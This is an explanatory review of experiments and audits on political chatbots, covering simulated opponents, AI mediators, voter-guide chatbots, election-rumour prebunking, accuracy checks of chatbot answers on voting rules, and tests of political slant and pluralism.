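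The chatbots may also have been more moderate in conversation than on the questionnaire. The researchers had another AI model rate all 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the chatbot contradicted stereotypes. Chatbots that represented a party averaged 2.83, and those that discussed pets averaged 1.33. The two groups differed less consistently in friendliness and empathy, so the researchers suggested that the warmth came more from information than from kindness. They may be right, but part of the gap in ratings was inevitable because the chatbots that discussed pets had no party stereotypes to contradict.

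A chatbot that exaggerates how far apart the parties are makes people more accurate only if they exaggerate even more. On an issue where the parties are as far apart as people assume, the same chatbot would make people less accurate, and a perfectly accurate one would not reassure them. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured accuracy only on the environment. Their chatbots are not the only ones that exaggerate. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' placement of the American parties with people's answers and found that the models portrayed the parties as more polarized. Carefully written prompts reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating the chatbots against survey data, which would address the problem for any question that pollsters have asked.

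### An opponent who agrees and an ally who doesn't

People from the other party usually also disagree with you, so it is hard to tell whether party or opinion matters more in a conversation. A chatbot can present any combination of the two. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, wrote down their position, and then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk with a chatbot posing as a Republican who also opposed them.

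The researchers used conversations with a member of the person's own party who agreed with them as the baseline. Compared with these, conversations with an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties, by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5, mainly because warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points. Conversations with an ally who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt cooler toward their own party. That kind of reduction doesn't require people to understand their opponents any better.

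A disagreeing opponent also seemed to reduce the gap, by 3.0 points, but the effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. This result is hard to reconcile with the synthetic contact experiment, where chatbots with typical party views made people much warmer. The tasks may explain the difference. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to find out what the other party thinks, so participants had no position of their own to defend, while Kim and colleagues' chatbots responded to an opinion the participant had just written.

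Participants' own positions did not become measurably more or less extreme in any group, but those who talked with a chatbot playing an opponent who agreed with them placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale. It is unclear whether this made them better informed. Each participant rated a statement based on their own words, so no survey could show how many Republicans or Democrats really agreed with it. A Republican chatbot that supports abortion rights because a researcher told it to is poor evidence of what Republicans think. Participants partly recognized this, since they rated chatbots that defied expectations as less representative of their assigned party.

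When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from themselves.

### Arguing your own side or the other side

Teachers of debate often make students defend a view they reject, on the theory that people persuade themselves with arguments they had to invent. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with an AI opponent. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 about a subject such as postal voting or trade unions. Some defended their own view against the chatbot, while the others had to argue against their own view as the chatbot defended it. The remaining 58 wrote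 an essay alone, for or against their own view.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who argued their own side became more open-minded than the devil's advocates did. Immediately afterwards, the gap between how they judged people who agreed with them and people who disagreed had shrunk by 0.21 standard deviations more than it had among the devil's advocates. Their own opinions had also moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side.

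This may be because people who argue for their own view hear the opposing case from a well-informed chatbot, while people who argue against it hear an eloquent defence of what they already believe. Among people who argued against their own view, those who debated the chatbot reported understanding the other side's perspective 0.53 standard deviations less than those who wrote an essay. Among people who defended their own view, the chatbot group reported understanding the other side 0.74 standard deviations more than the essay group. The essay groups were very small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

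Among people who argued for the opposing side, feelings toward opponents improved more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win. The chatbot's tone made no significant difference for people who defended their own side.

Two weeks later, 350 participants returned for a second session. The devil's advocates now described themselves as slightly more inclined in general to see things from other people's point of view, by 0.17 standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people make themselves take time to affect them. They present this as an idea for later research, and the evidence is too weak to establish it. A third of the participants had dropped out, the comparison group of essay writers had shrunk to ten people, and 17% of the devil's advocates had never argued against their own view.

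### Chatbots that disagree while listening

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) varied a chatbot's conversational style while keeping its argument the same. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025, a GPT-4o-mini chatbot argued against whichever of the participant's positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy was most extreme. One version was blunt and avoided phrases that signal openness. Another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

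The blunt and attentive chatbots were equally persuasive, each leaving people's opinions less extreme than the control group's by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. But the attentive chatbot also made people feel warmer toward humans who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot's group. Because the second difference is larger, the blunt chatbot seems to have made people colder toward opponents while moderating their opinions.

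The first experiment also included a courteous chatbot that did not ask questions, and it did not warm people's feelings more than the chat about firefighters did. Being asked about their reasons may be what warms people's feelings, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that.

Participants picked up the attentive chatbot's style and wrote more courteously while they talked with it. But when the researchers asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different subject, they were no more courteous than the other participants. Hruschka and Appel did not follow up with people later, so it is unknown how long the warmth lasted.

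Courtesy also improved people's replies to a single message. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked people in Britain and the United States for their position on an issue they cared about, then had a language model write a counterargument. They randomly varied whether the counterargument relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it offered compromise, and whether the writer mentioned a party. They counted a reply as high-quality if it gave a clear reason or showed willingness to compromise, and contained no insults or partisan attacks.

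About 3,300 people replied. The researchers estimate that 47% of replies would be high-quality after a counterargument with evidence, respect, an offer of compromise and no party label, compared with 24% after one with none of these qualities. Evidence and respect also made people say they were more open to other views on the issue, but did not change their positions. The attentive chatbots did shift opinions, perhaps because they had at least six messages to argue their case.

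### AI between two people

A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment, run in October 2022, that paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and let them chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Every other turn, before that person's message was sent, the assistant offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

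Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant did, which mostly reflected feeling heard and respected. The partners' willingness to respect opponents' views and let them speak also rose by 2.5 points, or about 6 points in conversations long enough for four suggestions. The writers did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more respectful of opponents in general. The assistant did not affect anyone's position on guns. The researchers found no remaining effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

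Other teams have since tried AI in group discussions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which software on an online discussion platform recommended other people's comments to users. Participation increased, and users viewed the discussion more favorably. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), when AI participants joined a human discussion, fewer comments went unanswered and people expressed a wider range of ideas. Discussions among AI participants alone were more positive than human ones but covered a narrower range of ideas. These results show how well the discussions ran, but not whether people came to understand each other.

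### Drafting a statement that opponents can accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements that might express the group's common ground, and the members ranked them. They then criticized the top-ranked statement, the system revised it in response, and they voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

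Before showing anyone a draft, the system holds a simulated election. One language model writes candidate statements, for example 32 of them. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the drafting did.

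*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The same team obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

Some critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the purpose of discussion. A blog post for Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. In the experiment, participants wrote to the mediator, not to each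 other, so they could approve a statement without learning how anyone else had reached their view.

Others question the mediator's neutrality. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the system, since its designers had to decide what to optimize and how to combine people's preferences. Those decisions affect the outcome. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, but that the revised ones gave minorities more, which is a political choice. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, suggest that participants may have trusted the AI because they thought it was objective and misunderstood such choices. Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that an explicit voting rule at least makes the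 choice visible, and that designers can change it.

People may also be less willing to join a deliberation if AI runs it, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) call the AI penalty in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the reluctance is stronger in some groups and that this kind of research did not let people see what the AI could produce. Partisans did prefer a chatbot in the experiment on synthetic contact, but the alternative there was a stranger from the party they disliked.

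### What the researchers measured as understanding

These experiments use at least four measures of understanding. The strongest is in the study of synthetic contact, which compared people's beliefs about the other party with that party's real answers. Kim and colleagues recorded how close people thought the other party was to them. Zhu and colleagues asked people how well they had taken the other side's perspective, and participants in Walter's trial on Ukraine reported a better understanding of people with different views. These self-reports are easy to collect, but people can feel they understand an opponent and be wrong.

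Argyle and colleagues instead asked people whether they felt understood by their opponent. People can judge this better than the opponent can, but GPT-3 had often written the opponent's messages. The opponent may have understood the argument or may only have clicked to send GPT-3's wording. The Habermas Machine raises the same difficulty. It can write a statement that people on both sides accept, which shows that a language model can represent their views but leaves open whether the people themselves could represent the other side's.

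None of these measures shows whether users can state their opponents' reasons in a way the opponents would accept as their own. An Ideological Turing Test comes close to measuring this. People argue for a position, and judges try to identify those who don't hold it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, ran one with 203 students and no AI. The students wrote about or debated issues such as abortion, either from their own side or from the opposite one, and could earn more if fellow participants thought they were sincere and had the better argument.

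Right after writing for the opposite side, about 60% of students felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them, but only 38% did about two weeks later. Among students who had debated from the opposite side, the share was in the mid-40s at first and about half at the follow-up. This suggests that a live exchange has a more lasting effect. However, the writing groups had only 50 students in total, and the researchers ran the writing sessions after the debates, around the 2024 election, rather than assigning students at random.

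Students who convinced the judges did not warm to the other side more than students who failed to, so warmth does not seem to be a reliable sign that someone can explain the other side's views. The researchers used the judges' verdicts as an incentive and did not measure whether practice made students better at the task. The judges also did not necessarily hold the view in question.

The same method could test a chatbot. Dana, who opposes the congestion charge, could talk with one for ten minutes and then write the case for the charge as a supporter would. Supporters would read her text mixed in with texts by people on their own side and say which ones seemed genuine. If people who had talked with the chatbot about the charge passed as supporters more often than people who had talked with it about gardening, the conversation about the charge would have improved their understanding of their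 opponents' reasons. None of the AI experiments described here included such a test.

### Whether a chatbot replaces real contact

Even an accurate chatbot could do harm if people talked to it instead of to each other. Partisans mind talking to a chatbot less than talking to a person, which gives equal reason to expect that they will try it and that they won't go on to talk to real opponents. The best evidence that a simulated opponent can lead people toward real ones is that more people chose a real conversation after talking to a simulated opponent than after a chat about pets. However, the only alternative to a real conversation was thinking about death. Participants could not choose another chat with the AI, so the experiment did not test whether they would prefer it to a human opponent the next time.

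Evidence from what people say they would do is weaker still. Hruschka and Appel found that people were more willing to talk with a human opponent after the attentive chatbot than after the blunt one, by 0.29 standard deviations. But they did not compare the attentive chatbot with the chat about firefighters, so the blunt chatbot may just have put people off. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing after talking with a chatbot from the other party. But they asked about future discussions with the group that the chatbot represented, so some participants were thinking of opponents and others of their own party, whom most people would rather talk to anyway. Participants were also more satisfied with conversations with an agreeing ally than with any other kind, so companies that design assistants to please users would have little reason to offer the other kinds.

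Talking with real opponents does not reliably help either. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans to talk. Those who described their idea of a perfect day became warmer toward the other party's voters, but this effect had faded after three months. They did not become warmer toward that party's politicians, and their attitudes to democratic accountability did not change. Those who discussed their political disagreements did not become warmer.

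Lira Luttges and colleagues think that chatbots can succeed with political disagreements because nobody is there to judge the user. If so, the chatbot removes what makes talking with an opponent difficult. Earlier research found that contact between people from different groups reduces prejudice mainly by making them less anxious about the other group and more empathetic toward it, and less by giving them information. Someone who has learned from a chatbot that Republicans care about the environment may be just as nervous as before about having lunch with one. Testing this would require an experiment in which people use such a chatbot for months while researchers record how often they talk with real opponents and how those conversations go.

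## Chatbots as voter guides: what people learn and what the answers get wrong

Voters can also use chatbots to find out what is on the ballot and how to cast it. Some researchers have built chatbots for this and tested whether people learn from them. Others have checked the answers that general chatbots such as ChatGPT give to voters' questions.

### A chatbot for California's ballot measures

California's official guide to the November 2024 election ran to 144 pages. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot could make the guide easier to use. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each question, the program looked up relevant passages in the guide and gave them to the model to base its answer on, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

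The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters in October and gave each of them one of three ballot measures to look into: raising the minimum wage to $18 an hour, letting cities expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. About half the participants got BallotBot, and the rest got the guide's pages on their measure. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two were basic, with answers on the guide's first page or two, and three were in-depth, with answers further on.

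| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly a week later, without either tool | 66% | 66% |

Participants took the first quiz with the guide or the chatbot on the same screen, so the quiz measured how well they could find answers rather than what they had learned. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that people had pasted in. Being able to find answers is still useful to someone filling in a ballot at home. But the BallotBot group had no advantage a week later, when 80% of participants returned to take a second quiz from memory. The group also gave no better reasons for how they planned to vote, according to ratings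 by GPT-4.

Only about one in seven people opened their tool again during that week. Those who went back to BallotBot scored 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz than BallotBot users who didn't, and those who went back to the guide wrote better explanations than other guide users. But people chose whether to return, and those who returned to BallotBot were older and more often Democrats than those who didn't, so they might have scored higher anyway.

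Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot made people less overconfident, meaning less likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. On in-depth questions, overconfidence fell by a little over half. But the share of wrong answers fell by about the same proportion, from 24% to 11%, and average confidence did not change. The drop in overconfidence may therefore reflect only that people gave fewer wrong answers, not that they became better at judging what they knew.

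The chatbot also seemed to make people more curious. At the end of the survey, about 12% of BallotBot users clicked through to information about the other two measures, compared with 7% of guide users. BallotBot users also spent 20 seconds (80%) longer looking up a question of their own when invited to, but this is weaker evidence of curiosity, because typing to a chatbot takes time and they were no more likely to find the answer.

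BallotBot had no measurable effect on whether people said they had voted. Its effect on how they voted is much less certain. BallotBot users were more likely to report voting "yes" on each of the three measures, by 1.0 percentage point on the minimum wage, 8.6 on rent control and 9.0 on crime, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Each estimate is based on fewer than 270 people, and the plausible range for the crime measure runs from 3 points lower to 21 points higher. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of ordinary campaign contact in ballot-measure contests.

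### Guides to candidates and parties

A team at Stanford University built an AI voter guide using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan website about American elections. During the 2024 campaign, they tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever election information they preferred, which is closer to what voters would otherwise do than reading an official guide that researchers provide.

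According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less animosity toward the other party than the comparison group. Their chosen candidates also matched their policy preferences better. The stronger intention to vote doesn't conflict with BallotBot's lack of effect on turnout, since intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and 85% of BallotBot's comparison group said they had voted on their measure anyway. The difference in animosity may not last, since the warmth that people gained from talking with simulated opponents mostly disappeared within a week.

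The match between voters' views and their chosen candidates can improve in two ways. Suppose a Texan wants a higher minimum wage but plans to vote for a candidate who opposes one. The guide might lead her to switch candidates, or she might learn her candidate's position and adopt it, as party supporters often do. The match improves either way, but the guide has helped her vote according to the views she already held only if she switches candidates.

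Participants rated the Stanford guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. The British comparison of AI with human persuaders found that people are poor at noticing false claims in a conversation, so these ratings are weak evidence that the guide was accurate.

People's reports of how much they learned are uncertain for a similar reason. Many European voters use voting advice applications, online questionnaires that compare a person's views with the parties' positions. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version, and most participants agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards (the median rating was 5 out of 7). People who used chatbots every day had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never did. They may have learned more because they knew how to question a chatbot, or they may have given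 higher ratings simply because they thought well of chatbots, and only a test of knowledge could settle which.

A newer tool, CivicChats, is designed to improve people's reasoning as well as their knowledge. It can explain a ballot measure, argue against the user's position, or ask what values underlie that position and what would change the user's mind, according to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* Its developers have begun an experiment comparing these three modes with sources other than chatbots. They are assessing how well people understand a measure's trade-offs and how well they justify their position, which BallotBot did not improve.

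### Warning voters about false rumours

A chatbot can also warn people about a false claim before they come across it, which psychologists call prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. About 90% talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an AI-written article with the same content. In each format, some people got material refuting rumours about either noncitizens voting or dead and impossibly old people being on the voter rolls. The control group got neutral material about other election topics, such as making a plan to vote.

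Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims, including one about thousands of "ghost voters" in New Mexico, and rated how credible they were. People who had been warned believed the rumours less than the control group did, both then and when the researchers contacted them again after the election. They were also more sceptical of rumours their warning had not covered.

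The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. So few people read the articles that the trial could have missed a small difference between the formats. But the result fits the experiments by Walter and by Argyle and colleagues, in which a conversation had no clear advantage over a text with similar content. Articles are also cheaper to deliver than chatbot conversations.

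The warnings also increased trust in elections, with a somewhat larger estimated effect for the chatbot, but the researchers found no effect of that size after the election. They suggest that the election result may have hidden any remaining effect of warnings received one to three weeks earlier, because voters whose candidate wins tend to become more confident that the count was fair.

### From vetted sources to general chatbots

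BallotBot, the Stanford guide and the rumour chatbot each had a narrow task and used material its developers had chosen. When the passages BallotBot retrieved did not contain an answer, it replied that the information was not available, which happened in about 11% of exchanges. A general chatbot can instead answer from its training data, which may be older than the current rules, or from whatever websites it finds. People can also ask it about anything, including which candidate to choose.

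General chatbots have become more like vetted ones in that they now search the web and often find official pages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that six leading models mostly cited government sources when answering ordinary questions about voting. But the models' choice of sources had no clear relation to their accuracy. A model can find the right page and still leave out the deadline. General chatbots may therefore offer BallotBot's benefits only to the extent that their answers are as good.

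### How often chatbots get voting rules wrong

According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers in 2024 judged about half of the chatbot answers they saw to be inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that voters in California could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

Most later checks found far fewer errors, though they asked different things. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on common voter questions. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, asked about ten states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on seven AI products' answers to questions taken word for word from Google's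 autocomplete suggestions. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). Forum AI asked four chatbots about elections as part of a wider test on the news (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

| Check | Questions | Answers inaccurate or outdated |
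|---|---|---|
| States United, September–October 2025 | Voting and candidates | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates | 0% |
| Greene, reported by Bode and Groome, November 2026 | Voting rules | About 5% to 8% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules, in English | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | Voting rules | 13.9% |
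| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Elections in the news | Nearly 36% |

The fall to zero errors in the States United tests probably overstates the improvement. The second round covered three states instead of six. Partway through it, Google also began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which can hardly contain factual errors. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were such lists. ChatGPT kept writing full answers and also made no errors that the researchers could verify, so some of the improvement seems real.

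By contrast, de la Fuente and colleagues chose states where a model was especially likely to be out of date, so their figure may be too high for the country as a whole. But some of the mistakes did not involve complicated local rules. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as November 4, a day late. One in five answers from DeepSeek's V4 Pro relied on information from earlier elections.

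The quality of answers varies widely between chatbots. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions about voting accurately and completely, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%. Muse Spark, DeepSeek, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 61% and 66%. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers to questions about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's. Small gaps between models mean little, because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and a model can answer differently the next time. Companies also replace their models every few months, so any ranking soon goes out of date.

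Spanish speakers get worse answers. Across the six models, 55% of the answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. When Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner tested chatbot products, 32% of the questions about voting in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

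Chatbots deal better with well-known falsehoods than with local procedures. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions that assumed a false or misleading claim, such as one about noncitizens voting or tampering with voting machines. All six models usually refuted the claim when asked in English, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time. Muse Spark and Gemini avoided taking a clear position in about a fifth of cases. Chatbots probably handle these rumours better than local procedures because journalists and officials have refuted the rumours many times, whereas a county's rule on returning ballots may appear on a single web page.

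### Accurate answers that leave something out

An accurate answer can still cause someone to lose their vote. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a man that he can vote by mail but not mention that his state will reject the ballot unless he encloses a copy of his identification. De la Fuente and colleagues classed an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. Of the answers in English, 16% were incomplete and another 12% were inaccurate or outdated.

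Questions about who is running produced the most omissions in the States United tests. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. ChatGPT's rate was 35.7% for attorney general races and 28.6% for secretary of state races, while Google's was 42.9% for both. Every list of candidates for governor of Arizona was incomplete. At least nine people had declared there and others could still join, so a chatbot relying on an older page was bound to miss someone. Such gaps are likely to hurt little-known candidates most, since few websites mention them.

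A voter who gets an incomplete answer can still find the missing information if the answer points to the office that runs the election. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 55.6%. Both nearly always mentioned it when asked for the nearest polling place, because they could not answer that question without the voter's address. On other questions, ChatGPT mentioned the website in 33.6% of its answers and Google in 50%.

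Google's figure fell to zero after it switched from summaries to lists of links, but this exaggerates the loss. The researchers counted only recommendations in the text, and the lists had no text. Voters lost guidance on which link to trust, although the lists contained more than twice as many links as the summaries had.

### Asking whom to vote for

Bode and Groome report that people ask chatbots factual questions about elections much more often than they ask for a recommendation. But some people do want advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help.

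The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice before the Netherlands' parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and a chatbot from the French company Mistral the policy preferences of 1,500 invented voters and asked which three parties best fitted each voter, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It compared the results with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

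In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that one chatbot picked one of these two parties more than 80% of the time. The PVV came first slightly more often than GroenLinks-PvdA, so the chatbots did not simply lean left or right. Right-wing voters mostly got the PVV and left-wing voters mostly got GroenLinks-PvdA, while parties nearer the centre were recommended less often.

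The PVV was leading the polls at the time, and GroenLinks-PvdA was one of its closest rivals. Both names would have appeared constantly in news coverage used to train a chatbot, which may be why the chatbots suggested them so often. But a party's popularity is no reason to recommend it to a voter who disagrees with it. The chatbots hardly ever suggested the Christian democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even to invented voters whose views matched those parties' positions perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Popularity can't fully explain this, because the CDA was also closing in on the PVV in the polls. The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not think anyone had biased them on purpose (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

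Danish researchers also found that popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Based on a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election, they describe the models' own politics as centrist or left of centre (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). If a model leans centre-left on such a test but recommends far-right parties to many Dutch voters, its advice does not simply follow its own leanings and has to be tested separately.

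None of these checks measures how much chatbots' answers affect real voters. The Dutch voters were invented, so no real voter read or acted on the advice. Researchers also usually ask questions from a blank account, whereas a chatbot may have stored a good deal of information about a regular user from earlier conversations. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying how answers differ between users, but the team told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

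The Stanford guide's results may not apply to general chatbots. People who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own views, while the general chatbots in the Dutch test often failed to name the party that fitted a voter best. But the American voters mostly had two serious candidates to choose between, and the Dutch had many parties, which makes matching harder. The Stanford team plans to compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that draws on vetted election data, more directly with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each answers.

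## Tests of whether models present a range of political views

Anyone who tests a chatbot for political neutrality must first decide what a neutral answer would look like. A researcher can check an answer about a voting deadline against the official date, but there is no such reference for whether a state should abolish the death penalty. Many tests give models political questionnaires and score them as if they were voters. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that neither the zero point of such a questionnaire nor the spread of public opinion is inherently neutral, and that multiple-choice answers differ from the answers users get to open questions.

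Three newer standards rely on human readers. One measures whether readers see a slant in an answer, another whether they find their own views in it, and the third whether opposing sides approve of it equally.

### Whether readers see a slant

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. More than 10,000 Americans then judged the slant of the answers, as Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). These raters compared answers against each other without knowing which model had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

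On 18 of the 30 questions, people judged nearly all the models' answers to lean left. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in seven companies' models, so conservative suspicion of AI does not fully explain the result. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models ranked second, although Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promoted them as unbiased.

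One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer that supported abolition on the grounds that it promotes fairness and respects human life. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers found such answers less slanted and of higher quality.

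An answer can also have no visible slant because it contains very little. If a model refuses to discuss the death penalty, it favours neither party, but the user learns nothing about why people disagree. Hall adds that cautious answers may favour the status quo. If a model responds to every proposed reform by listing considerations on both sides, the easiest conclusion is to leave the law alone.

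The lean probably comes partly from the models' training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the training data behind three fairly small open models. Most documents had no political lean, but there were between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy areas, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and in most models the correlation was already present before post-training. This does not prove that the data caused the lean, and the leading companies do not publish their training data.

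Whether an answer leans politically also depends on where a country's political middle is. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test conducted before Sweden's parliamentary election. Six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok moved away from the middle on migration, crime and gender.

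This does not contradict the American results, because an answer that takes tax-funded health care for granted would be considered left-leaning in Texas but ordinary in Stockholm. A model can also average out as centrist by leaning left on some issues and right on others, without giving both sides of any issue.

### Whether people find their own view in the answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the views that people hold appear in an answer. They named their measure, the OvertonScore, after the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable. For a single question,

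coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer ÷ viewpoints in the window

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A score of 1 would mean that every group of people found its view in every answer.

To find out which viewpoints exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view and voted on whether they agreed with statements that other participants had written. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. A viewpoint counted as represented if its group gave an average rating of at least 4.

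On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented only the group wanting stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (about 5%) would have a coverage of 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The researchers also calculated coverage weighted by group size, on which the same answer would score about 0.66.

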